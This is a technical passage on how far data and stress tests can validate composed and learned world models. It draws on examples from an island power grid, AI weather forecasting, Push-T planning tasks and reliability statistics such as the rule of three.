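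Feedback can distort estimates even when the parameters are identifiable. When a random disturbance lowers the frequency, the controller adds power, so low frequency and high power tend to occur together. A method that treats power as unrelated to the disturbances will partly attribute the low frequency to the extra power. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) reports that most standard algorithms of the type it reviews give biased estimates for this reason. Engineers need methods designed for feedback, some of which use knowledge of the controller.

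All of this applies to modules, because a module's neighbours act on it much as a controller does. In a power grid, the power that consumers draw depends on the voltage, and the voltage depends on the power they draw. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) uses small disturbances inside this loop to estimate how consumers respond. The method needs a persistently exciting input and feedback from the rest of the grid that is complex enough to avoid a fixed proportion like the −0.7 above. The grid in that study happened to meet the second requirement, though it wasn't designed to.

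### Learned world models trained on one policy

The island's records also fit a third model, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, in which the plant has no effect. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) proves that a learned world model can make this mistake without any sign of it in its test results.

Let T(z, u) be the state that really follows when an agent takes action u in state z. Suppose all the training data come from one expert policy, a rule π that selects the action π(z) in each state. Training then compares predictions with reality only where u = π(z). Consider the predictor

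T̂(z, u) = T(z, π(z))

A predictor that ignores the action it receives and always predicts the result of the expert's action has zero error on the training data and on any new data from the same expert. Holding back some of the expert's episodes for testing therefore cannot expose the flaw. Testing other actions in the same states can, because if two actions lead to different results, the predictor must be wrong about at least one of them.

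The proof assumes an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. Real demonstrations vary more, so Nam and colleagues tested how far trained models depend on the expert's habits. They wrote eight variants of four simulated tasks, with new goals. In the original Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, so when the agent is far from the block, most of its recorded movements are towards it. In the Avoid-T variant, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. They checked that the positions and actions in the variants were individually common in the training data, although many of the combinations were rare.

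They trained each model only on the original task and then let a planner use it to choose actions. The table shows the planner's success rate in percent. LeWorldModel learns from images and actions together, Sensorimotor World Model also learns to infer which action led from one observation to the next, and DINO-WM uses an image encoder already trained by other researchers. The last column is for a predictor that received the true positions instead of images.

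| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Stack-T (new position for the block) | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Extract-Peg (pull the peg out) | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

The collapse on Avoid-T seems to come largely from how two of the models interpret images, since the predictor with true positions succeeded every time. But that predictor also did much worse at pulling pegs out and somewhat worse at stacking. The new goals may be harder to plan for, so prediction errors are more direct evidence. On Stack-T, the errors of the three predictors with true positions were 70 to 476 times as large as on Push-T, though the Push-T errors were very small. Errors grew far less in most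 variants where the agent only had to move through free space. The models had the most trouble when objects pushed or gripped one another, where an action's effect depends on an interaction.

Nam and colleagues also looked for the expert's influence directly. They held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much a model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in regions where the expert nearly always behaved the same way. This is what one would expect if the model had partly learned to predict the expert, though they point out that low sensitivity to actions doesn't prove a prediction wrong.

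One of their theoretical results supports building models from modules. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, the training data need to cover only the combinations of those few variables, and the model can then handle combinations of the whole state that are absent from the data. The island's plant module, for instance, needs data on orders and frequencies but not on every kind of weather. The result assumes that the model has learned each dependence correctly and can identify which regime applies, such as contact or free motion. It also assumes that the list of variables affecting each part is complete, and a missing coupling violates this assumption.

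### Observation and intervention

Researchers in causal inference have a more general theorem about the limits of passive data. They distinguish three levels of question. Observational questions are about what an onlooker will see, interventional questions are about what will happen if someone changes something, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below. For example, what an onlooker sees is what happens when nobody intervenes.

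*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, as showing that for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine interventional or counterfactual quantities. Some other causal model would produce exactly the same observations but predict a different result for an intervention. Collecting more observations doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows their distribution perfectly.

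Suppose the utility raises the price of electricity whenever the weather turns cold. Heating increases demand at the same time, so the records show high prices together with high demand. The same records could come from an island where the higher price cuts demand by a fifth, or from one where the price has no effect but people need less heating. A demand module trained on these records could predict next winter's demand well under the old pricing rule and still be wrong about demand under a new one.

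The theorem doesn't make every interventional question unanswerable. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) belongs to a line of work on when analysts can calculate the effect of an intervention from observations, given assumptions expressed as a causal graph. If the price sometimes stayed low on cold evenings for reasons unrelated to demand, the utility could compare those evenings with other cold evenings. It would have to assume that nothing else influenced both price and demand, which it could not confirm from the records alone.

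*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models in which the information missing even after unlimited observation grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of possible couplings between modules grows in the same way, from 6 among three modules to 90 among ten. The paper's models are a worst case, and a real island has far fewer couplings than it could have. But someone has to know which couplings are absent, either from experiments or from understanding how the island works.

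Safety arguments depend heavily on questions about interventions. In the self-driving car example from Zou (2026), *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a predictive model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility deteriorates or the sensors become less reliable.

### Rejecting a model

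Even when the records cannot single out one model, they can rule out others. Prajna (2003), in *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation*, developed a way to prove that a model is inconsistent with a recorded trajectory. In the accompanying slides, Prajna argues that "model validation" is a misnomer because data can only invalidate a model.

Suppose a model of the island predicts that, after a fault, the frequency deviation x shrinks at a rate of p·x per second, where p is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Allowing for meter error, the record shows that x was between 0.9 and 1.1 at first and between 0.5 and 0.6 four seconds later. To test the model, consider the quantity

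B = x·e^(0.3·t)

If the model is right, B can never increase, because x shrinks at least as fast as the exponential grows. But B was at most 1.1 at the start and, according to the record, at least 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.66 after four seconds. The engineer has therefore shown, without trying the values one by one, that no value of p in the range could have produced this record.

A barrier certificate B is a function of the state, the parameters and time whose existence proves that the model is inconsistent with the observations. Prajna's method searches for such functions by convex optimisation, which computers can do efficiently. It covers a wide class of models, including hybrid ones, which combine gradual change with sudden switches such as a plant disconnecting itself.

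The certificate rules out the model for a whole range of parameter values, using only one trajectory. If the search for a certificate fails, the engineer learns little, because one may exist that the method couldn't find. A model that isn't rejected may also be wrong in ways the trajectory doesn't show. For example, records made under the controller u = −0.7·x fit both pairs of a and b, so no correct invalidation method could use them to reject either pair.

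Later methods extend the idea. Harirchi and Ozay's *Model Invalidation for Switched Affine Systems* (2015) writes the test as a standard optimisation problem for systems that switch between several linear modes. It also uses the test to detect faults in a running system, because new data that the model cannot explain may mean the system has changed. Halder and Bhattacharya's *Model Validation* replaces the strict verdict with a probabilistic one, which suits models that are useful despite occasional errors.

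### Adding a discrepancy term

Engineers often want to keep a model that they know to be imperfect. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding a term for the model's own error when fitting it to data. In its simplest form, their equation is

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here η(x, θ) is the model's prediction under conditions x with settings θ, and δ(x) is the discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model at its best settings. They represent δ by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and estimate θ and δ together.

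A change in θ can be offset by a change in δ, so different pairs of values can fit the same data. Suppose that when the island loses x units of power, the frequency really falls by 3x + 0.2x² units, but the model predicts a fall of θ·x. If the data cover losses of up to 2 units, θ = 3 with δ = 0.2x² fits perfectly, and so does θ = 3.4 with δ = 0.2x² − 0.4x. Both fits give the same predictions within that range. Far from the data, a Gaussian process for δ with an average of zero drifts back towards zero, so at a loss of 6 units the two fits would predict falls of about 18 and 20.4, compared with a real fall of 25.2.

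In 2014, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan fitted a model that left out friction to data from a simulated machine. When they included no term for the discrepancy between the model and the machine, their estimates were biased and too confident. Adding the term made predictions correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the machine's true parameter only when they also supplied realistic prior information about the discrepancy.

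In the island example, knowing that the discrepancy starts at zero with zero slope would be enough to identify θ = 3. To predict the fall at a loss of 6 units, the utility would also need to know how the discrepancy grows. It would have to learn this from another source, such as the physics of what the model omits, because the data up to 2 units cannot determine it.

In a composed model, where the term is added also matters. A term added to the final output works like a more flexible flux correction and may no longer apply once developers replace a module. A term added to each module's output is more informative, but estimating it requires measurements at the interface.

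### Widening a model until it contains the data

Another approach accepts the model's errors and bounds them. In reachset-conformant identification, engineers add an uncertain quantity w to the model's equations and let it take any value in a set W. The model then predicts a set of possible outputs at each moment, called the reachable set, instead of a single value. The engineers choose the smallest W for which every recorded output lies inside the corresponding reachable set.

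If the model is x' = 0.5·x + w and the largest one-step error in the island's records is 0.2, then letting w range from −0.2 to 0.2 is enough to cover every recorded error. Over a long run, the effects of successive values of w add up to at most 0.4 in either direction, so the model predicts a band extending 0.4 above and below the path it would follow with w = 0. If this band never reaches the unsafe frequencies, the model is safe.

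That conclusion applies to the real system if the model is reachset-conformant, meaning its reachable sets contain everything the real system could do, at every time and in every permitted case. Nobody can establish this from a finite record. Lützow and Althoff (2024) acknowledge in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that engineers can check conformance for the recorded samples but cannot prove it in general.

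Reachset conformance also supports only some kinds of safety claim. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare it with two stricter relations. Reachset conformance treats each moment separately, so it supports claims such as "the frequency never falls below 49 hertz". A claim such as "whenever the frequency drops below 49.5 hertz, it recovers within a minute" depends on the order of events, so it needs trace conformance, which requires the model to be able to reproduce each output record as a whole. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the internal states too, and supports claims about them.

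For trajectories nobody has recorded, the same paper gives a statistical guarantee. If engineers fit d bounds to n recorded trajectories, the expected probability that the model covers a new one is at least

1 − d / (n + 1)

A stronger version holds with a stated level of confidence. With 5 bounds and 500 trajectories, the model covers a new trajectory with at least 95 percent probability, and the chance that an unlucky sample makes this false is below one in a million. Raising the 95 percent to 98 takes about 1,160 trajectories. In 2,400 trials with a simulated pendulum, coverage fell below a bound stated with 99 percent confidence 5 times, and up to 24 would have been acceptable.

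The guarantee can also extend to joined models. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that if every module is reachset-conformant, so is the composed model, whether the modules form a chain, run side by side or form a feedback loop. For loops, they assume that a module's input depends only on earlier outputs. The model's connections must also include everything the real connections can do. The theorem therefore covers errors that grow as they pass between modules, but not an effect that travels by a route the model leaves out, such as through the town pump that supplies the plant's cooling water.

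For the statistical guarantee to carry over, the conditions in which each module is tested must also be statistically interchangeable with those it will meet inside the joined system. A plant module tested between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz doesn't satisfy this if the joined system sometimes sends it 48 hertz. Testers can meet the condition by using module records that fit together at the interfaces, but these amount to records of the whole system, so much of the convenience of testing modules separately is lost.

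The researchers tried the method on a car brake, with one module for the hydraulics and one for the friction between pad and disk. The composed model's predictions contained all eight recorded braking runs but were less precise than those of a model whose uncertainties they had fitted jointly. In another experiment, they fitted a single model to six runs, and its predictions also contained the two they had held back. But by the formula, fitting six bounds to six runs guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent. The researchers say that a useful guarantee would need many more runs and, in particular, more varied inputs, since all eight runs used the same sequence of pressure commands.

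Their next experiment shows why the inputs matter. They doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller and recorded another run. The pressure rose faster, and for part of the run it was outside the set that the old model had predicted. They then enlarged the model's uncertainty so that it contained the new run as well, but they could do this only because they had recorded the new controller at work.

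The same would happen on the island. Suppose the utility adopts the model with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, and allows an error of 0.2 per second. Every record made under the old controller falls within that error, even if the true values are 1.2 and 1. With the controller off, the model predicts that a deviation of 1 will be no larger than about 1.3 after ten seconds, but with those true values it would be about 6.2.

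Probing would reveal the mistake, but the statistical guarantee would then not cover ordinary operation. Lützow and colleagues' conformance guarantee requires the recorded trajectories to come from the same distribution as those on which the model will later be used, so a bound based on tests designed to excite the system holds only for tests of that design. Records of ordinary operation meet the requirement while the old controller is in use, but they may not separate a from b. An AI controller that chooses different actions changes the distribution again. To collect trajectories that represent its behaviour, the utility would have to let it run the plant before the proof was complete, including in conditions too dangerous to create on purpose.

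## What do out-of-distribution stress tests reveal?

In an out-of-distribution stress test, testers run the model under conditions deliberately unlike those used to build or tune it, and compare its predictions with the true outcome, taken from old records or a more detailed simulator. This lets them study some dangerous conditions without creating them. They learn much less when they have no true outcome. If the utility feeds its model a storm worse than any on record, it sees what the model predicts and may find that the software crashes or returns a negative demand, but it can't tell whether a plausible-looking prediction is right.

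Testers mainly use four designs, which expose different interaction errors.

| Design | On the island | Interaction errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a whole regime | Build and tune every module without records from winter storms, then predict the storms | Couplings and feedback loops whose effects are too small to notice in calm weather |
| Push one factor beyond its usual range | Predict a boiler fault twice as large as any in the tuning data | Modules receiving inputs outside their own tested range; corrections that fit only one size of event |
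| Combine familiar factors in an unfamiliar way | Predict a boiler fault during the evening peak, after tuning on daytime faults and on peaks without faults | Contradictory assumptions, such as two modules relying on the same battery |
| Search automatically for the worst failures | Let software choose the weather, the faults and the controller's orders | Any of these, if the inputs it can change trigger them |

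### Withholding the strongest cyclones

The clearest example of withholding a regime from training comes from weather forecasting. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network trained only on weaker tropical cyclones can forecast the strongest ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

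They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that advances the state of the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. The data came from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The lower the pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full data
- the data without any moment at which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5
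- a control of the same size, from which they removed random moments but no strong cyclones
- two versions without strong cyclones in just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category. They counted a cyclone as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals.

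Networks trained on the full data or the control forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat understated their strength. Networks trained without strong cyclones hardly ever predicted a pressure below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all forecasts from these restricted networks stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, while almost all forecasts from the other two groups fell below 970. A forecaster relying on the restricted networks would have expected a much weaker storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

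Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because the restricted networks did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Checking the range of each variable would not have revealed it either, because the training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures. Those storms work differently, and they often have low pressure without strong winds.

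The networks whose training data left out strong cyclones from just one basin did much better on that basin's storms, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. They evidently applied what they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and his co-authors expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test this because retraining those models from scratch would have taken far more computing power. The storms were real, but the researchers measured success against ERA5, which understates cyclone winds.

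### Newer weather models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported a similar weakness in three newer models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected the heat, cold and wind values from 2020 that broke local records for 1979 to 2017. The AI models mostly did better across all weather than the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, but the physics-based model did better on the record-breaking values at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft limit.

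Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that this pattern doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate. Each of the three models gives a single forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes. A model trained to minimise squared error, for example, learns to predict the average of those outcomes. Suppose 38 degrees is the correct average forecast for each of a hundred days, and the actual temperatures range from 35 to 41. A tester who keeps only the days above 40 degrees will find every forecast more than 2 degrees too low. Raising the cutoff to 40.5 makes the shortfall larger, even though the forecast of the average was correct.

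They therefore tested four newer AI models that produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the probabilities of different outcomes. The score they used penalised both missed records and false alarms. In two-day forecasts of heat over land in 2022, the AI models scored 18 to 34 percent better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble at the old records, and 55 to 62 percent better at thresholds two standard deviations beyond them. Results for wind were more mixed.

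But the evidence at the higher heat threshold is thin. Only 28 cases exceeded it, counting each map cell and time separately, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the advantage also came from fewer false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2, one of the four AI models, scored 17.9 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble.

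Van Velthoven and his co-authors also found that the choice of reference data could reverse a ranking. They retested the older AI models on the temperature records of 2020. All three had smaller errors than the physics-based model when measured against ERA5, but the physics-based model did best when measured against the European Centre's own analyses. Both references are reconstructions, so the reversal doesn't show which model was closer to the real atmosphere.

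Cyclone forecasts have also improved. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. In 2025, the best AI model predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, but it understated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained partly on a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models issued at least a day later.

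These studies contradict the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records. But none of them repeats the withheld-cyclone experiment, because nobody removed the strong storms from the newer models' training data. It is therefore still unknown whether a current model could forecast a Category 5 cyclone after training only on weak ones.

### When an event is new only locally

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, according to ERA5. The highest twelve-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from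 equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere ("translocation").

To test whether GraphCast's forecast for Dubai relied on similar storms elsewhere, researchers changed its training data so that those storms never brought more than 30 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, then trained the model further on the changed data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, though it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The model had therefore relied on storms elsewhere. But this is weaker evidence against extrapolation than removing those storms from the training data would provide, because the changed data taught the model that such storms bring at most 30 millimetres. A model trained without them might have behaved differently.

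The Dubai storm also combined familiar factors in an unfamiliar way. The northward wind and the humidity were both within the range recorded near Dubai, but a wind that strong had never carried such humid air there. The combination had occurred many times elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. Testers therefore have to look for similar cases in all of a model's training data before they call a condition new to it. For example, a demand module trained on ten islands might predict this island's first great surge because another island has already had one.

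### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can test learned world models in simulated tasks by changing one factor and keeping everything else fixed. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this and demonstrates it on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table shows a planner's success rate, in percent, with each of three learned models. PLDM, like LeWorldModel, learns to interpret images and predict movement at the same time.

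| What the researchers changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Background colour | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Agent's colour | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Agent's size | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Agent's shape | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Block's size | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Block's shape | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Changing the background colour does not affect how the block moves, yet it reduced the success rate of two models from about half to 6 percent. Presumably, the part that turns images into internal values passed unfamiliar values to the part that predicts movement. Composed models can fail in the same way when one module gives another inputs outside the range it was tested on. Because the researchers changed only one factor, they could identify the cause of the failure, which is much harder when several factors change at once.

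Maes et al. also ran 256 trajectories in each of four progressively less familiar settings: the expert's training data, new data from the same expert, random actions, and random actions with colours, shapes, sizes and other visible features changed as well. Prediction error was higher in the less familiar settings. But in every setting, for both of the models examined this way, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a tester could not have used an error threshold to separate plans that would work from plans that wouldn't.

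One likely reason is that a planner only has to rank actions correctly. Suppose the island's controller can respond to a fault in two ways, and the frequency would fall to 49.10 hertz after the first and 49.06 hertz after the second. The controller still picks the better response if its model overstates both frequencies by 0.20 hertz, but it picks the worse one if the model is exact about the first and overstates the second by 0.05 hertz. For a safety guarantee, however, the model with the larger error is more dangerous, because it would predict 49.1 hertz when the frequency really falls to 48.9. Testers therefore need to measure both the prediction error and the outcome of decisions based on the predictions.

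### Searching for the worst failures

A tester who changes factors by hand may never try the conditions that matter. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents BasinLens, a method that uses software to search for them. The search allows only "natural" inputs, meaning starting positions, goals or opening actions that the simulated task would accept, so it can't succeed by feeding the model corrupted images.

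1. Try a few inputs at random, running both the world model and the simulator, and score the difference between them.
2. Fit a statistical model that estimates the score, and the uncertainty about it, for every input not yet tried.
3. Propose inputs with a high estimated score or high uncertainty, along with inputs that differ in one respect from the worst found so far.
4. Test the most promising proposal and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.
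5. Retest the worst inputs with fresh random seeds, and test their close neighbours too.

The last step is necessary because the simulations involve chance, so some of the highest scores will be high by luck.

On Push-T, each search had 64 tries among 12,016 possible inputs. BasinLens found at least one input above a fixed error score in 54.7 percent of searches, compared with 10.9 percent for random choice. A standard search method without the one-change proposals did so in 40.6 percent, and its difference from BasinLens could be due to chance. In a separate set of tests, inputs near the worst ones had an average error score of 1.25, about twice that of inputs near randomly chosen ones, so many failures covered a region of similar conditions rather than a single point.

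The search also worked on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. In one case, changing only the agent's starting position increased the error in its predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. But no search method was best everywhere, and in four studies with Atari games, random choice or the standard method did best.

Shi and his co-authors warn that their results don't show how often failures would occur in use. The software deliberately searches for bad cases, and the valid inputs it finds may be rare. Developers can use the results to decide where to look for a fault, but they would need a different kind of sampling to bound the failure rate.

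Other searches look for extreme events instead of model errors. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. It made small changes to the starting conditions until a weather model produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Such storms are useful for emergency planning, but they don't test the weather model, because nobody has observed what would follow from the altered conditions. A search through the island's model for dangerous evenings would likewise find only dangers that the model can represent.

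### From small environments to composed models

The experiments with Push-T and similar tasks mostly test single learned models in small environments, where a simulator supplies the correct outcome for any input. We therefore can't use their success rates and error scores to estimate how often a composed model of a power grid would fail. The methods carry over better to composed models, as does the finding that a model can keep its average accuracy while failing completely on a regime missing from its training data.

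Withholding data is harder when several teams build the modules. If the utility wants to know whether its model could have predicted a storm, it has to remove the storm's records from the data behind every module and from any later tuning of the whole. Even then, an engineer who remembers that salt spray caused short circuits on the coastal lines will include the effect in her module. Withholding is therefore a cleaner test of learned modules than of hand-written ones.

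A tester of a composed model can also record the interface values during each stress test. If the grid module sends the plant module a frequency at which the manufacturer never tested the plant module, the tester knows which module to investigate, even without a true outcome for comparison. The tester can also check the relations between outputs. In the cyclone experiment, even the networks trained on the full data broke the physical balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, although they forecast the storm's strength fairly well.

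Researchers could soon run such tests on composed models that imitate a simulator. SamudrACE's developers, for example, could train its atmosphere and ocean modules on CM4 data that excludes the strongest El Niños, then check whether the joined model can still produce one that strong. CM4 would provide the correct outcome, though only for its own simulated climate.

### How many combinations can tests cover?

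Suppose a more detailed model of the island has 20 modules, each with five regimes. The plant's regimes might be normal running, start-up, a boiler fault, low fuel and shutdown. There are 190 pairs of modules, each with 25 combinations of regimes, which makes 4,750 pairwise combinations. There are 142,500 three-way combinations, and about 9.5·10¹³ complete ones, in which every module has a specified regime. At a million tests per second, trying all the complete combinations would take about three years.

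Fortunately, each test covers many smaller combinations at once. The table shows four tests for three modules with two regimes each.

| Test | Plant | Grid | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Intact | Ordinary |
| 2 | Normal | Cable out | Surge |
| 3 | Boiler fault | Intact | Surge |
| 4 | Boiler fault | Cable out | Ordinary |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so half of the eight complete combinations are enough to cover every pair. Software testers call such a table a covering array. It leaves out the case in which the boiler fails, a cable is out and demand surges at the same time.

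The saving grows with the number of modules. For five modules with five regimes each, 25 tests are enough. Suppose the modules and the regimes are each numbered from 0 to 4, and there is one test for each pair of numbers a and b in that range. In that test, module j runs in regime (a + j·b) mod 5. The regimes of any two modules then determine a and b, so each of their 25 combinations occurs in exactly one test.

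This extends to 20 modules if they are arranged in a grid of four rows and five columns. The first 25 tests treat all modules in the same column as one module, and the next 25 do the same for each row. Any two modules are in different columns or different rows, so at least one batch covers all their combinations. The 50 tests therefore cover all 4,750 pairs.

Each test contains 1,140 three-way combinations, so the same 50 tests cover at most 40 percent of all the possible ones. Covering all of them takes at least 125 tests, and 2,000 random tests would almost certainly be enough.

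A computer can easily handle those numbers, but a whole-model test also requires the utility to know what really happens in each combination. The utility can't make a winter storm coincide with a boiler fault, but it can count how many of the 4,750 pairs occur in its records and list the missing ones. The count and list describe the tested range more accurately than the number of years of data does.

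### Do only a few factors matter?

Covering pairs or triples makes sense if most failures involve only two or three factors. The main evidence comes from software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the system, one or two factors were enough to trigger between 70 and 97 percent of the failures, and up to three were enough for 89 to 99 percent. No failure required more than six. The paper argues that if no fault involves more than n factors, testing every n-way combination is as good as testing every possible input. This assumes that the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and that each variable has a small number of separate values.

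Their figures also come only from failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs eight rare conditions at once may go unreported for years, so the true share of such faults could be higher.

Models of the physical and social world often violate both conditions. Whether an air conditioner's compressor stalls depends on exactly when in the alternating-current cycle a fault begins, which a list of five regimes would probably not include. The order of events also matters. In the 1996 blackout, each line that failed shifted its load to others, so the same failures in a different order might have had a different result.

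Effects in the physical world also add up. Suppose the island has 20 districts, a surge in each adds 2 megawatts, and the plant can keep up with a rise of 20 megawatts. The plant falls behind only when at least eleven districts surge together, and tests designed to cover every pair or triple of surges may never include such a case. Eleven surges at once would be extremely rare if they were independent, but a television final makes all 20 happen within seconds. A tester who had listed "television final" as a regime would have found the problem by changing a single factor, so the number of factors in a failure depends partly on how the tester describes the world.

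There is also reason for optimism, because many physical effects directly involve only a few variables, and exposing a model's error can take fewer conditions than causing a disaster. The 1996 blackout took several failures in a row, but a test at a single plant could have exposed a faulty steam turbine model.

Shi and his co-authors provide a small piece of evidence from learned world models. They searched 431 combined changes to Push-T for cases among the worst 5 percent. A version of BasinLens that took pairs of factors into account found one in 96.1 percent of searches, compared with 80.3 percent for the ordinary version and 82.8 percent for random choice. Another version, which ignored pairs and explored around several bad inputs at once, did just as well, so the improvement doesn't establish that pairs explain many failures.

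The finding about software is therefore a good reason to test all pairs, and triples where possible, but a composed world model that passes those tests may still have errors.

### Couplings that nobody imagined

Every test design depends on someone listing the conditions to test. The cyclone researchers knew which storms to remove, and BasinLens changes only the inputs that its users define. A covering array can include every combination of the listed regimes and still omit a factor that nobody listed.

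Stress tests on the real system can reveal couplings that testers hadn't thought of. The island's model, for example, leaves out the pump in the town that supplies the plant's cooling water. If the list of tests includes a local power cut and the utility tries one on the real island, the pump stops, the turbine overheats, and the engineers discover the connection. If they try it only in the model, the turbine keeps running. A more detailed simulator would help only if its developers had known about the pump, and records would help only if the town had lost power while the plant was running and somebody had logged both.

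Asking more people for conditions to test makes the list longer, but nobody can tell when it is complete. Even for the simple falling-sphere model that Spiegel et al. used, no participant found every assumption on the group's list. There are far more conditions to list for an island with 50,000 inhabitants, and some, such as how people will respond to an AI system that runs their power plant, may not exist until the system is running.

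## How much does a run of passed tests prove about rare failures?

A utility that can't list every condition can still sample them. If it runs an end-to-end prediction check on every disturbance on the island, its tests will include conditions nobody had thought of, whether they come from the weather, the machinery or the fifty thousand people who live there. If the model passes every check, the number of checks puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to be wrong.

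### The rule of three

Call each check a trial, and say that the model fails a trial if its prediction misses the log by more than the tolerance. If it fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

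Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one in a thousand, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If the island has one disturbance a day, 3,000 trials take about eight years and three million take about 8,200 years.

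Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. "Probably" is fairly weak here, because a vehicle that failed at a rate of exactly one in a million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, the test supports an upper bound of only three failures per million miles.

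The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the island's 3,000 disturbances came in clusters during 100 storms, and the model either handles a whole storm or doesn't. The utility then has only about 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to 3 percent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the statistics to cases where the assessor doubts that the trials are independent.

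The trials must also come from the conditions of use, which may change once an AI system takes control. Hand-picked tests don't qualify. For example, passing 50 tests that cover every pair of regimes doesn't give a bound of 3/50 on the failure rate, because the tester chose the combinations and they didn't occur at their natural rate.

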